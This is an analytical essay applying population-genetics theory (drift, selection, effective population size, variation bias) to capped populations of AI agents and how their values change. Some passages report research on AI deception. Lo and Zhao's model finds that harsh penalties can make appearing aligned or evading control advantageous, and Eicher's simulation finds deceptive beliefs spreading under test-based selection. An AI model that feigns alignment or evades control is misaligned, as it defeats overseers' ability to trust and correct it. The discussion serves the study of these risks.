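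Comparing agents of the same variant with each other helps separate luck from advantage. If some A agents leave ten copies and others leave none for reasons that the copies do not inherit, such as which customers they happened to serve, the inequality is due to luck and lowers Ne. Consistent differences between A and B are due to advantage and belong in s. Copying of AI agents could easily be very uneven, because an operator who finds one agent that works well can start 1,000 copies of it the same afternoon. The log would look the same whether that agent was better or had been given an easy week of work.

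The variety in a population gives another way to estimate its effective size, Ne. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* recounts Kimura and James Crow's result that, for traits that do not affect copying, the diversity a population settles at depends on 2 × Ne × μ, where μ is the chance that a copy is a new variant. If one copy in 200 is new, this quantity is 10 when Ne is 1,000, and two agents picked at random would belong to the same variant about 9% of the time. When Ne is 20, the quantity is 0.2 and they would match about 83% of the time. An auditor who knew how often copying introduces differences could therefore estimate Ne from the frequency of matches, without a full record of who copied whom.

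One fleet can also have several effective population sizes at once. Deffner and colleagues stress that every cultural trait has its own, because people learn different things in different ways. Suppose 1,000 agents share one set of weights, take their instructions from a few prompts that operators borrow from each other, and pass their own notes to their successors. A habit recorded in the notes could drift as it would in a population of 1,000, while one that comes from the prompts would drift much faster because there are only a few prompts. A habit fixed in the weights could not vary within the fleet. An agent's honesty might depend partly on all three, so no single N would describe how it changes.

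### Bottlenecks and releases

A population that shrinks for a short time drifts quickly while it is small, and growing back does not undo the effect. The effective size over several generations is therefore close to the harmonic mean of the sizes, which gives small numbers great weight. Deffner and colleagues use the example of a population that has 1,000 members in nine generations and 10 in one. The ordinary average is 901. The harmonic mean is

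10 / (9/1,000 + 1/10) ≈ 92

because the one small generation contributes 0.1 to the denominator and the nine large ones together contribute only 0.009.

Deffner and colleagues compare this population with one that stayed at 500 throughout. If one act of copying in ten produces something new, they expect 223 different variants in the stable population and only 41 in the one that is now twice as large. The figure of 41 is probably too low, because at such a high rate of innovation new variants would largely replenish the population within ten generations. They acknowledge that culture may recover from bottlenecks much faster than genes do. The harmonic mean measures how much drift occurred over the period, not how much variety exists at the end.

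Introducing a cap could create a bottleneck. If a regulator ordered an operator to cut a varied fleet from 30,000 agents to 100, and the operator chose the survivors at random, a variant with a 1% share would have about a 37% chance of losing every running copy. A variant with a 10% share would almost certainly survive.

Developers create a much tighter bottleneck whenever they release a model. During training, they save the model's state at intervals as checkpoints. They then choose one checkpoint and start every public copy from it, so the population passes through a single individual, however many copies they run. Replacing the ten in the example above with a one gives a harmonic mean of 9.9. Even this is too high, because a population of one preserves no inherited differences and the approximation fails for such small numbers.

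Whether a value changes by selection or drift depends on how the developer chooses among candidate models. Suppose a company has eight candidates and releases the one with the best test results. It has selected for whatever the tests measure. If the candidates also differ in a value unrelated to the results, the company has in effect picked that value at random, which is drift. In both cases the population is the eight candidates. The released instances affect later models only if the developer uses what they learned, or the records of their work, to build the next candidates. Otherwise they resemble an animal's skin cells, which divide many times but pass nothing to its offspring, and a cap on released instances would change neither the strength of selection nor the amount of drift in the values of successive models.

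When a population grows, its "effective size" can mean two things. Suppose a developer starts 10,000 instances and tosses a coin each time to decide which of two checkpoints to copy. About 95% of the time, each checkpoint will end up with between 49% and 51% of the instances. The effective size is 10,000 if it is measured by how far chance moves these shares, but two if it is measured by shared ancestry, because half of all pairs of instances come from the same checkpoint. Deffner and colleagues define both measures and show that they agree when the population's size is constant. Rapid growth from a few parents protects the proportions among them but cannot restore variants that were missing at the start.

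### Three kinds of cap

The theory fits best where a rule sets one ceiling for all variants and lets them compete for the slots. If the ceiling is 1,000 and all the slots are full, a variant can gain a slot only when another variant loses one. If the variants' traits influence who gets a free slot, selection and drift both act, and the product of advantage and effective size determines which has the stronger effect. If traits have no influence, as when a regulator fills the slots by lottery, only drift acts. The effective size may be far below the ceiling. If three companies held all 1,000 slots and each ran one model throughout, the effective size would be about three.

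A regulator could instead give each variant its own quota, such as exactly 100 instances for each of ten approved variants. When an instance stops, its operator replaces it with another of the same variant. Each variant stays at 100 instances regardless of its popularity, so neither selection nor drift changes the numbers. Competition may move to something the quota does not cover, such as each variant's share of computing power or its influence over decisions.

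The numbers stay fixed only while every quota is full and the list of variants is closed. If 100 is a maximum, customers may leave some variants, which would change the shares again. If new variants can replace old ones on the list, they compete for ten places, so N for that competition is ten. Within a quota, instances that pass on notes or fine-tuning to their successors can still evolve as a population of 100. A developer might also register a trivially changed model as a new variant to get a second quota, so the regulator would need a rule for how different two variants must be.

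The strictest cap is a fixed roster, which lists the instances that may run and allows no replacements. While all of them keep running, neither selection nor drift can change the number of each variant. Once instances begin to shut down, the variants' shares can shift, either by chance or because operators switch off the agents they like least. But nobody makes new copies, so no variant can grow in number. A roster of seven A agents and three B agents could become all A after three shutdowns, yet it would never contain more than seven A agents. An individual agent can still change. One that runs for two years and learns from its work may end up with values quite unlike those it started with, and a limit on copies does not prevent this because no copying is involved.

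## How strongly selection acts on AI values

A cap lowers the population size N, but whether chance outweighs selection depends just as much on the selection coefficient s. Nobody appears to have measured s for a particular value among working AI agents. The closest evidence is on how quickly new models displace old ones, which measures the advantage of a whole model rather than of any single value.

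### Estimating an advantage from changing odds

A variant's odds are its share of the population divided by the combined share of all other variants. Suppose an operator refills every slot once a round, and each agent of a new variant leaves r times as many copies as each rival agent. The variant's odds then multiply by r every round, on average, whatever its share. Changes in share are a poor measure of how strongly selection acts, because the same advantage adds many percentage points to a variant at 50% and almost none to one at 99%.

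If a variant rises from 10% of the slots to 50% in four rounds, its odds rise ninefold, from 1/9 to 1. So r⁴ = 9, which gives r = 1.73 and s = 0.73. Biologists often report the natural logarithm of r instead, which is 0.55 a round. The two measures are nearly equal for small advantages but differ for large ones like this. On either measure, Ns reaches 1 between one and two agents, so drift would dominate only in a population of about two. In a population of ten, a variant with this advantage that starts as a single agent would take over 42% of the time, compared with 10% for a neutral variant.

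This estimate assumes that selection caused the whole rise, which is safe only in a large population. In a neutral Moran process, a variant that starts at 10% has a one-in-five chance of reaching 50% at some point, whatever the population size, but chance can take it there faster in a smaller population. With 1,000 agents and complete replacement every round, the standard deviation of the change due to chance is about two percentage points over four rounds, so chance cannot explain a rise of 40 points. With ten agents, the standard deviation is about 18 points, so chance will sometimes produce a rise that large.

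### How fast models replace one another

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build products on AI models. Within a month of Claude 4's release in 2025, the share of Anthropic's users on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16%, and 45% were using Claude 4 Sonnet. The odds that an Anthropic user was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than another Anthropic model fell about 26-fold.

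The value of s depends on how many rounds of choosing took place in that month. If each user chose once, the alternatives together had an r of about 26. If users reconsidered every day, r was about 1.11 per round, and Ns would reach 1 at about nine users. If they reconsidered every hour, s was only 0.0045, and Ns would reach 1 at about 220 users. A single choice per user is probably closest to the truth, because a company that has set up its software to call one model usually leaves the setting alone until something prompts a decision, such as a new release. Starting a thousand agents from that setting does not add a thousand choices.

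Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found a similar replacement on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models. He tracked daily use from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, its use rose as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, and no competitor visibly lost any. Fradkin concluded that some releases mainly replace existing models while others expand the market.

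A population at its cap cannot grow, so figures from a growing market don't apply to it directly. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), weekly use of closed models from the top four American laboratories on OpenRouter rose almost fortyfold after DeepSeek released R1, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Their share still fell from 64% to 23%, because use of all other models grew about 230-fold. Their odds, meaning the ratio of their use to all other use, fell sixfold. In a population already at its cap, the same fall in share would have required the laboratories to shut down nearly two-thirds of their agents.

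The usage data also don't fit a constant advantage. Fradkin found that demand for a new model jumps and then levels off within a few weeks, and that popular applications use several models side by side. With a constant r above 1, the newcomer's odds would keep multiplying until the old model was gone. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also reports frequent turnover among the leading models, with no single model dominating every use. A newcomer may have a large advantage among the customers whose work it suits and none among the rest, so its average advantage shrinks as the first group finishes switching.

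Established models can also keep their users for reasons unrelated to quality. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes old and new versions of open-weight models running side by side, and suggests that customers stay with a version that has passed their tests and that they have tuned their prompts for. It also warns against using a snapshot of demand to measure replacement. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes a "Glass Slipper" effect, in which a good early fit between a model and a user's needs keeps that user for a long time. Langfuse (2025), a monitoring software company, reported that GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, still had the highest average share of use on its platform over the 12 months to September 2025, at 24.2%.

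All these sources count users or tokens, whereas a copy cap would count running instances. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) comes closer because it counts publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines. Until September 2025, the lead among the program's ten most common versions followed its release cycle, but from October a version from 2024 led. People rarely choose software because it is out of date, so the old version's rise is weak evidence that it had any advantage in use. One person starting it on thousands of machines could have produced the same pattern.

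### From the advantage of a model to the advantage of a value

Even a good estimate of a model's advantage reflects its price, speed, skill and reputation as well as its values. Most builders in Menlo Ventures' survey were not choosing between developers. Over the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not switched, and only 11% had changed provider. When Claude 4 Sonnet displaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, customers moved to a newer model from the same developer and accepted whatever differences in values came with its better performance.

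Market data alone therefore cannot give s for honesty or for willingness to break rules. An operator could estimate it by offering customers two versions at random, identical except for one value, and counting which version they renew. Suppose customers compare the versions directly. With a 10% advantage, one version wins 52.4% of the choices, and the operator would need about 1,800 choices to distinguish this from an even split at two standard errors. With a 1% advantage, it wins 50.25%, and the operator would need about 160,000 choices, or 1,600 complete rounds of replacement in a population of 100 agents. A cap tight enough to make a 1% advantage effectively neutral would also make it almost impossible to detect inside the capped population.

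### The traits that a cap affects

Nobody knows s for most values, but we can calculate from the theory how large s must be for a given cap to matter. Suppose a regulator cuts a population from 100,000 agents to 100. The table, calculated from the Moran formula, gives a new variant's chance of taking over as a multiple of a neutral variant's chance in the same population.

| Advantage s | N = 100,000 | N = 100 |
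|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 9.1 |
| 0.73 | 42,000 | 42 |

Capping the population at 100 agents instead of 100,000 makes a trait effectively neutral only if its advantage is between about 0.00001 and 0.01. Traits with smaller advantages were already governed by chance in the larger population, and selection still governs those with larger advantages after the cap. The limits of this range are gradual, but they are always close to 1/N for the two population sizes, so a cap that cuts N a thousandfold affects a thousandfold range of advantages. Tightening the cap from 100 agents to ten would raise the upper limit to about 0.1.

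The same band applies to disadvantages. Suppose a habit of admitting uncertainty reduces the number of copies made of an agent by 0.01%. In a population of 100,000 agents, a new variant with this habit has about one two-thousandth of a neutral variant's chance of taking over. In a population capped at 100, it has 99.5% of the neutral variant's chance. The cap would protect the habit from selection, but it would equally protect a habit of petty dishonesty that reduced copying by the same amount.

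The values that customers notice most are probably above the band. A support agent that refuses a tenth of reasonable requests, or a companion agent that flatters its users, could easily gain or lose more than 1% of its renewals. If so, selection outweighs drift for those traits at a cap of 100. A difference that shows up only in rare situations is more likely to fall inside the band. Suppose two variants behave differently in one task out of 1,000, and each such task changes the chance of renewal by 10%. The overall advantage is then about 0.0001 if agents are renewed after every task, and about 0.01, the band's upper edge, if they are renewed after every 100 tasks.

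Values that no chooser can see, such as how an agent would act in a situation that has never arisen, are already neutral if they do not affect copying in some other way. A hidden value can affect copying by using up resources. For example, an agent might spend 5% of its computing time checking that its advice will not harm anyone. Customers who cannot see the checks may still notice that it finishes 5% less work. If it then leaves 5% fewer copies, a new variant that makes the checks has about 3% of a neutral variant's chance of taking over a population of 100, and 79% of that chance in a population of ten.

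Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled competition between AI lineages mathematically. In their model, an aligned instance gives up some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses everything to replicate itself. Every lineage benefits from a thriving human population, so those benefits alone do not favour the lineages that help. Selection favours alignment only because instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure and can fail together, after which humans may choose to restore those that helped them. If humans cannot identify the helpful instances accurately enough, selection favours no alignment, even when the AI systems cannot recover without human help.

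Lo and Zhao's result concerns long-run growth under selection, not drift in a small population, but it shows why an invisible good value is not necessarily neutral. They also found that when evaluation is imperfect, punishing self-directed systems more severely is not always better. Weak penalties fail to deter self-direction, and very strong ones can make appearing aligned or evading control more advantageous than complying. Selection may therefore act strongly on the appearance of a value while the value itself provides little advantage.

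### Values that spread with capabilities

An operator who copies a model copies all of its weights, so customers who choose it for its programming skill also spread whatever values its training produced. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, a term John Maynard Smith and John Haigh introduced in 1974 for genes that become common because they sit near a favoured gene on the same chromosome. Sexual reproduction reshuffles chromosomes and eventually separates most genes from their neighbours, but exact copying keeps all of a model's traits together.

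Suppose a new variant has a skill that makes it leave 50% more copies and a bad habit that reduces that number by 5%. Its overall fitness is 1.5 × 0.95, or about 1.43, and the variant takes over about 30% of the time in a population of either ten or 1,000. A variant with only the habit would take over about 8% of the time among ten agents, where drift can outweigh its small disadvantage, and practically never among 1,000. When the habit hitchhikes on the skill, the combined advantage is large enough that capping the population at ten barely changes the odds.

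Hitchhiking can also produce random change in values without any drift in capabilities. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 agents are blunt and 700 are tactful, and that this difference doesn't affect how often they are copied. One agent then acquires an improvement that doubles its rate of copying, and its descendants take over. If the improvement was equally likely to arise in any agent, the population has a 30% chance of becoming entirely blunt. Drift alone would give the same probability, but it would take about 600 generations on average to make the population uniform, while the takeover takes about 20.

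The geneticist John Gillespie named this process genetic draft, and in a 2001 paper he asked whether population size is relevant to a species' evolution at all. In a large population, random differences in how many copies each agent leaves average out, but chance still affects which agent gets the next big improvement. If AI capabilities keep improving in large steps, values that do not affect copying could change quickly and at random in a population of any size. A cap would then add drift to a process that already involved a good deal of chance.

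The values that accompany a capability need not be random, because the training that produces the capability may also change the values. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, tracks the values of one open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through the later stages of its training. Values related to safety became stronger while the model learned from example answers, and weaker when it then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers could predict the changes from this second stage fairly well from the dataset before training, with a rank correlation of 0.741. A developer could use such a method to predict how training on a useful dataset would also change a model's values.

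Model merging weakens the correlation between values and capabilities. Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them, and works best when both models descend from the same base. If one model programs well but flatters its users, and another from the same base is candid but programs badly, a successful merge could be candid and program well. Repeated merging would combine the same value with many different skills, much as sexual reproduction combines the same gene with many others. The value's own effect on how often a model is copied would then begin to matter, and if that effect was small, it could fall within the range where a population cap makes a difference.

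In practice, skills and values are only partly separable. Models do not store them in separate weights, so merging two models may weaken both or combine the worse skills of one with the worse values of the other. Training a new model on an older one's answers can also transfer more than the intended skill. Experiments in 2025 on "subliminal learning" found that models could acquire preferences from seemingly unrelated strings of numbers. Values that an operator writes into a system prompt are easier to separate from skills, since the operator can reuse the prompt with new weights.

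### Selection inside a training loop

An experiment from 2026 directly measured strong selection on values, although the competitors were a model's answers and not whole agents. A researcher fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. Each model was then trained on its own output over repeated rounds, writing six candidate answers to each prompt in every round. A judge, usually also a model, compared each candidate with an alternative and kept the two it preferred. The researcher trained the model on the kept answers and measured its values on separate prompts before the next round. The measure for models trained to prefer gambles was the share of answers that chose the risky option. Models trained to write insecure code answered three questions about their own coding habits, and the answers were scored from 0 to 1 for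 how insecure they were.

The analysis used a principle from animal breeding. When a farmer keeps only the heaviest animals, the next generation changes more if the herd varies widely in weight and the farmer's choices closely follow weight. Here, the equivalents were the spread of the six candidates' value scores and the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences, called agreement. The predicted difference between the kept answers and the whole pool was spread times agreement. In 367 rounds, this product accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual differences.

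The product needs no additional constant because the constant would be close to 1. If the six scores follow a bell curve and the judge ranks them perfectly, the best two average about 0.95 standard deviations above the pool. One round can move a value by nearly a full standard deviation, which is very strong selection by the standards of breeding or natural populations.

Forecasts of a run's final value based on first-round measurements were wrong by 0.118 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while forecasts of no change were wrong by 0.431. The researcher also intervened in two runs. In one, the pool had become almost uniform and the value had stopped moving. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread and let the judge move the value again. In the other, the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale, and replacing the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky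 answer reversed the climb. Each intervention was tried only once, so the results support the explanation but don't establish how reliably either intervention works.

Chance did not dominate, even though each pool held only six answers, because the judge's preferences were often strong and each round combined the results from many separate pools. If the judge ignored the value, the two answers kept for each prompt would still differ from their pool's average by about 0.63 standard deviations, by luck. Averaged over 100 prompts, this difference would shrink to about 0.06. The number of candidates per prompt is therefore a misleading value for N, as a headcount of agents can be.

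Chance sometimes decided the direction of selection. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), some moved up the scale and others moved down. The judge's agreement depended on the answers it saw, and each round of training changed the next round's answers. A small chance difference early in a run could therefore change what the judge favoured later, and selection then enlarged the difference. A single run would look like steady selection towards one end of the scale, and only comparing runs could show that it might as easily have gone the other way.

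The project lasted five weeks and covered short runs of two small models, so its numbers may not carry over to frontier systems. Each run had only one model, with no rival agents to displace, so a cap on copies would not have affected the process. The same process would apply to any company that lets a model generate its own training data and filters the results with a judge, even if that company ran a single agent.

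### A simulated population of 300 models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates competition between whole models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief is scored on how good it looks on a test (its alignment signal) and on its true value to the world. Models with better test results leave more copies in the next generation. True value has no direct effect on copying, so it can spread only through its correlation with the alignment signal.

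Eicher varied that correlation and the strength of selection separately. When the correlation rose from 0 to 1, the average final true value rose from −0.028 to 0.398, and the share of deceptive beliefs (those with a good test score and a negative true value) fell from 35% to zero. When the correlation was fixed and the selection setting rose from 1 to 15, the final true value stayed between 0.174 and 0.227. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner.

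The simulations don't establish that the strength of selection matters little for values, or that a cap which weakened it would have little effect, because their population was large enough for selection to outweigh drift even at the weakest setting. *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier write-up of the simulations, describes a population of 300 models with 50 beliefs each, run for 100 generations. A model's test score is roughly the average of its 50 beliefs, so the starting models' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14. At the weakest selection setting, a model one standard deviation above the average leaves about 15% more copies than an average one, so Ns, the population size multiplied by this advantage, is about 45.

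Selection was therefore far above the threshold at every setting. Drift would have mattered as much as selection for such a model only if the population had shrunk to about seven, or the selection setting had fallen to about a fortieth of the lowest value tested. Eicher describes the simplest simulations as under the effect of drift, but judging by these numbers, they were under strong selection on test scores, with true value hitchhiking.

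A short calculation reproduces the main results. Without mutation, selection can at best find the best of the 300 starting models. The best of 300 random draws is normally about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, which is a test score of about 0.4. Eicher's populations ended at 0.39 to 0.43. The winner's expected true value is its test score times the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the default in the earlier write-up, the expected true value is about 0.2, near the middle of the range that Eicher found across selection settings. Any selection strong enough to find one of the top models gives nearly the same result.

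Eicher also ran versions in which beliefs came from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster was 10% of the starting mixture, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population, which Eicher calls troubling. The two percentages are not comparable because many beliefs in the neutral cluster also qualify as deceptive, having a slightly negative true value and a positive test score. With the cluster settings in the earlier write-up, about 30% of all beliefs qualify before any selection, so the simulation is little evidence that selection greatly increased deception from that starting mixture.

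Mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with new ones, made selection strength matter more for test scores. At the strongest selection setting, the average final score was 0.70 without mutation and 0.96 with it. But true value fell slightly, from −0.058 at the weakest setting to −0.083 at the strongest. Linking related beliefs, so that the same questions tended to activate them together, raised scores further, and Eicher argues that it allowed beliefs with poor test signals to spread alongside better ones. Improving the test's ability to detect true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores.

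In the simplest version, when the test had no correlation with true value, the final true value averaged close to zero but varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.12, about the same as the variation among individual starting models. In each run, selection found a model that did well on the test, and the whole population inherited that model's true value, which was a matter of chance. Raising the population from 300 to 300,000 would have produced a winner with a better test score, but its true value would have been just as random.

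## Where new variants come from, and which way they lean

In the simplest version of Eicher's simulation, the starting models were about as likely to have good values as bad ones. New versions of real agents may be less evenly balanced. For example, fine-tuning might make agents less candid more often than it makes them more candid, even if customers have no preference. This tendency of new variants to differ from their parents in one direction more than another is called variation bias. Drift has no direction, but when variation is biased, a drifting population still changes in a predictable direction.

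The Price equation separates selection from changes introduced in copying. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it as a sum of two terms. The selection term measures how far the agents that leave more copies differ from the average, and the other term measures how far copies differ from their parents. Suppose ten agents score 70 out of 100 for candour on average. If the more candid ones happen to leave more copies, the parents' average, weighted by the number of copies each leaves, might be 70.2. If each copy also scores one point below its parent, the next generation averages 69.2.

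In a small population the selection term is mostly luck, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Random changes of 0.2 points per generation add up to only about two points over 100 generations because most of them cancel out, while a steady loss of 0.05 points per generation adds up to five.

### The long-run odds of two values

The earlier calculation with the Moran formula assumed that each variant produces the other equally often. Now let G (for gain) be the chance that a copy of an agent with an unwanted value has the wanted value, and let L (for loss) be the chance of the reverse. The wanted variant's relative fitness is r, and Φ(r) is the chance that a single agent of that variant takes over. A population of N makes N copies per generation, so it switches to the wanted value at a rate of N × G × Φ(r) and back at a rate of N × L × Φ(1/r).

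Over a long period the population must switch in each direction equally often. The time it spends with the wanted value, divided by the time it spends with the unwanted one, is therefore

(G / L) × Φ(r) / Φ(1/r)

As in the earlier calculation, Φ(r) / Φ(1/r) equals r^(N−1), so

long-run odds of the wanted value = (G / L) × r^(N−1)

The first factor describes only the source of new variants, and the second only selection. N appears only in the second, so a cap changes the influence of selection but not the bias in new variants. Sharma, Das and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this result in *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution*, and show that the exponent is N − 2 if an agent shuts down first and the survivors then compete to fill its place. This difference hardly matters unless the population is tiny.

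The table gives the share of time that a population holds the wanted value.

| Source of new variants | Fitness of wanted variant | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 against the wanted value | r = 1.01 | 9% | 10% | 21% | 99.95% |
| No bias | r = 0.99 | 50% | 48% | 27% | 0.004% |
| 10 to 1 for the wanted value | r = 0.99 | 91% | 90% | 79% | 0.04% |
| 10 to 1 against the wanted value | r = 0.99 | 9% | 8% | 4% | 0.0004% |

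The top row could describe agents that admit when they are unsure. Customers renew these agents 1% more often, but each round of fine-tuning is ten times as likely to remove the habit as to restore it. A population of 1,000 almost always has the habit because selection keeps removing the variants that lack it. A population of ten has it only about 10% of the time, barely more than if customers had no preference, so a tight cap does harm here.

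In the second row, new variants gain and lose the wanted value equally often, but agents with it leave 1% fewer copies. The value might be a refusal to flatter, for example, if customers slightly prefer flattery. A population of 1,000 almost never has this value, while a population of ten has it about 48% of the time. A tight cap helps here, but only by bringing the odds close to even. It helps much more in the third row, where the developer's training favours the wanted value and the market selects against it.

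Selection can make up for a bias if the population is large enough. With a 1% advantage and a bias of 10 to 1 against it, the wanted variant fills the population half the time at N = 232. A bias of 100 to 1 only doubles the required size, to about 464, because each additional agent multiplies the wanted variant's odds by 1.01, while the bias reduces them only once. A large advantage can overcome the bias even under a tight cap. If the wanted variant copies twice as fast, it fills a population of ten 98% of the time despite a bias of 10 to 1.

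The N in the exponent is the effective population size, which was about 20 for the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents. If variation were biased 10 to 1 against the wanted value and selection gave that value a 1% advantage, the fleet would hold it about 13% of the time. It could therefore lose a value to variation bias even without a cap.

### Bias without a preference

A bias of 10 to 1 towards bad values could arise even from a source that doesn't favour them, because there may be more ways for an agent to be bad than good. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* extends the formula to many variants. In its model, each variant's long-run share is proportional to its share without selection times a factor that grows with its fitness. Suppose one variant handles complaints honestly and ten others mislead customers, each in a different way. If all 11 are equally likely to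 arise, a population without selection will be honest one-eleventh of the time, as in the top row of the table at N = 1.

The same pattern appears in thermal physics. A cold system settles into its lowest-energy state, while a hot one moves among all its states and spends most of its time in whichever kind is most numerous. *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) made the analogy with evolution mathematically precise. High fitness corresponds to low energy and a small population to a high temperature, so tightening a copy cap is like heating the system.

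The bias can also grow as a population improves. Sharma and colleagues modelled populations in which a new variant's fitness is drawn at random, independently of its parent's. When the population is close to the best possible variant, nearly every new variant is worse, so the long-run result depends heavily on how well the population rejects harmful variants. A well-behaved group of agents may be in the same position, since most random changes would make it worse.

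The effects of a mutation bias can depend on population size. In some bacterial species, mutations lean towards the DNA letters A and T, and in others towards G and C. Mendez, Fritsche and colleagues (2010), in *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations*, simulated proteins under different biases. A lean towards A and T made proteins more water-repellent, which helped them stay folded but made them more likely to misfold and clump together. Fitness was highest with a lean towards A and T in small populations, with a lean towards G and C in intermediate ones, and with almost no lean in large ones.

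Most bacterial lineages that moved into host cells, where their effective populations shrank, shifted towards A and T. Mendez and colleagues suggest their model as a possible explanation, but the correlation could have others. In the model, a mutation bias in the direction selection favours can also partly compensate for weak selection.

### When new variants are common

The odds formula still assumes that new variants are rare, which is often false in a population of 1,000 agents. If one copy in 200 loses the wanted value, five agents lose it each generation.

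*Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* gives a method that works for any rate of new variants. Extending it to unequal rates changes the top row of the table. If one copy in 200 loses the wanted value, one in 2,000 gains it, and the advantage stays at 1%, a population of ten still has the wanted value in about 10% of its agents on average. In a population of 1,000, the figure is only about 45% instead of 99.95%, because selection cannot remove the unwanted agents as fast as copying produces them. If only one copy in a million lost the value, the figure would again be above 99.9%.

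A cap of ten would therefore still do harm in this case, but less than the simple formula suggests. Lifting the cap would not solve the problem, since even an unlimited population would have the wanted value in only about 54% of its agents. Reducing the rate of harmful changes would help more than lifting the cap.

### Language models as the source of variation

Chemistry can make some biological mutations more likely than others, but a mutation isn't more likely to occur because it would be useful. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this Darwinian process with two others. In Lamarckian evolution, offspring inherit improvements that their parents acquired, much as a cloned agent inherits its parent's notes. In agent-directed evolution, AI systems produce the variants. The paper mentions FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use AI to generate solutions to problems, test them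 and keep the better ones, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², which improve AI agents in the same way.

If a language model writes the new variants, its tendencies become a variation bias. This bias is hard to see in a working system because selection acts at the same time. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) therefore removed selection. They gave a model a short program, asked for a changed version, and repeated the request with each new version for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, however good or bad. If a program broke the rules of the language, the model had up to five more tries before a backup model took over. Each chain was in effect a population of one, in which each new variant replaced the previous one.

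The programs were instructions for moving an agent around a grid, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward". The researchers counted the different programs and the different skeletons that each chain visited. A skeleton is a program with its particular tests, directions and actions left blank, so changing "turn left" to "turn right" produces a new program with the same skeleton.

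The main experiment paired each of 50 differently worded instructions for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with each of three starting programs, making 150 chains. In another 150 chains, run for comparison, a conventional algorithm replaced a random part of the program with random code.

The random chains visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons on average, while the median chain from the language model visited only about ten skeletons. Of the model's chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so in most chains over 93% of the steps returned to an earlier skeleton. Most chains produced little that was new after the first 50 to 100 steps. One spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

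The wording of the instruction made a large and unpredictable difference. The researchers chose four of the instructions and ran each 30 more times from one starting program:

| Instruction | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
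| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

Repeated runs of the same instruction gave similar results, so the differences were not due to luck. Asking for exploratory changes did as well as random mutation. Asking for small changes may explain part of the contrast, since a model can comply by swapping one direction for another. But 300 small changes could have added up to a large one, and in these chains they mostly did not.

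The range was even wider in a comparison of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. Each model had only one run per instruction, so the ranking is less certain than the results for Gemini.

The small number of distinct programs in each chain is evidence that the model restricts variation, but not that it leans in a particular direction, because each chain might get stuck near its own starting point. If the model leaned one way, chains from different starting points would arrive at similar programs, which these counts do not measure. Gurkan and colleagues cite an image experiment that comes closer to testing this. Hintze and colleagues had AI systems repeatedly turn text into pictures and back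 into text, and 700 separate runs converged on 12 kinds of picture.

The study measured the structure of toy programs, and programs with the same structure can behave differently. Its design is still the best available for measuring variation bias, and an operator could adapt it to study values. A model would rewrite an agent's system prompt 300 times in succession, the operator would accept every version, and each would be scored for candour. At N = 1 the odds formula reduces to G / L, so the proportion of candid versions late in the chain would estimate the bias. The operator would have to use the same model and instruction that produce its real variants, because both strongly affected the study's results.

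A shared source of variants would also make separate populations change together. Suppose 100 companies each run ten agents under a cap, and candour does not affect copying. With unbiased variants, about 50 of the companies would have candid agents at any time, though not always the same 50. If all the companies used one model to write their new prompts, and that model removed candour ten times as often as it restored it, only about nine companies would have candid agents.

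### Harris's theory of self-designing AIs

The odds formula assumes that a population can return to a value it has lost. This is plausible for a simple trait such as candour, but an advanced AI that designs its own successor may never produce the same program twice. Harris, of University College London's Institute of Neurology, therefore replaced the usual back-and-forth mutation with an infinite tree of possible designs. Each program can lead to several successors, each with its own probability, and no path returns to an earlier program.

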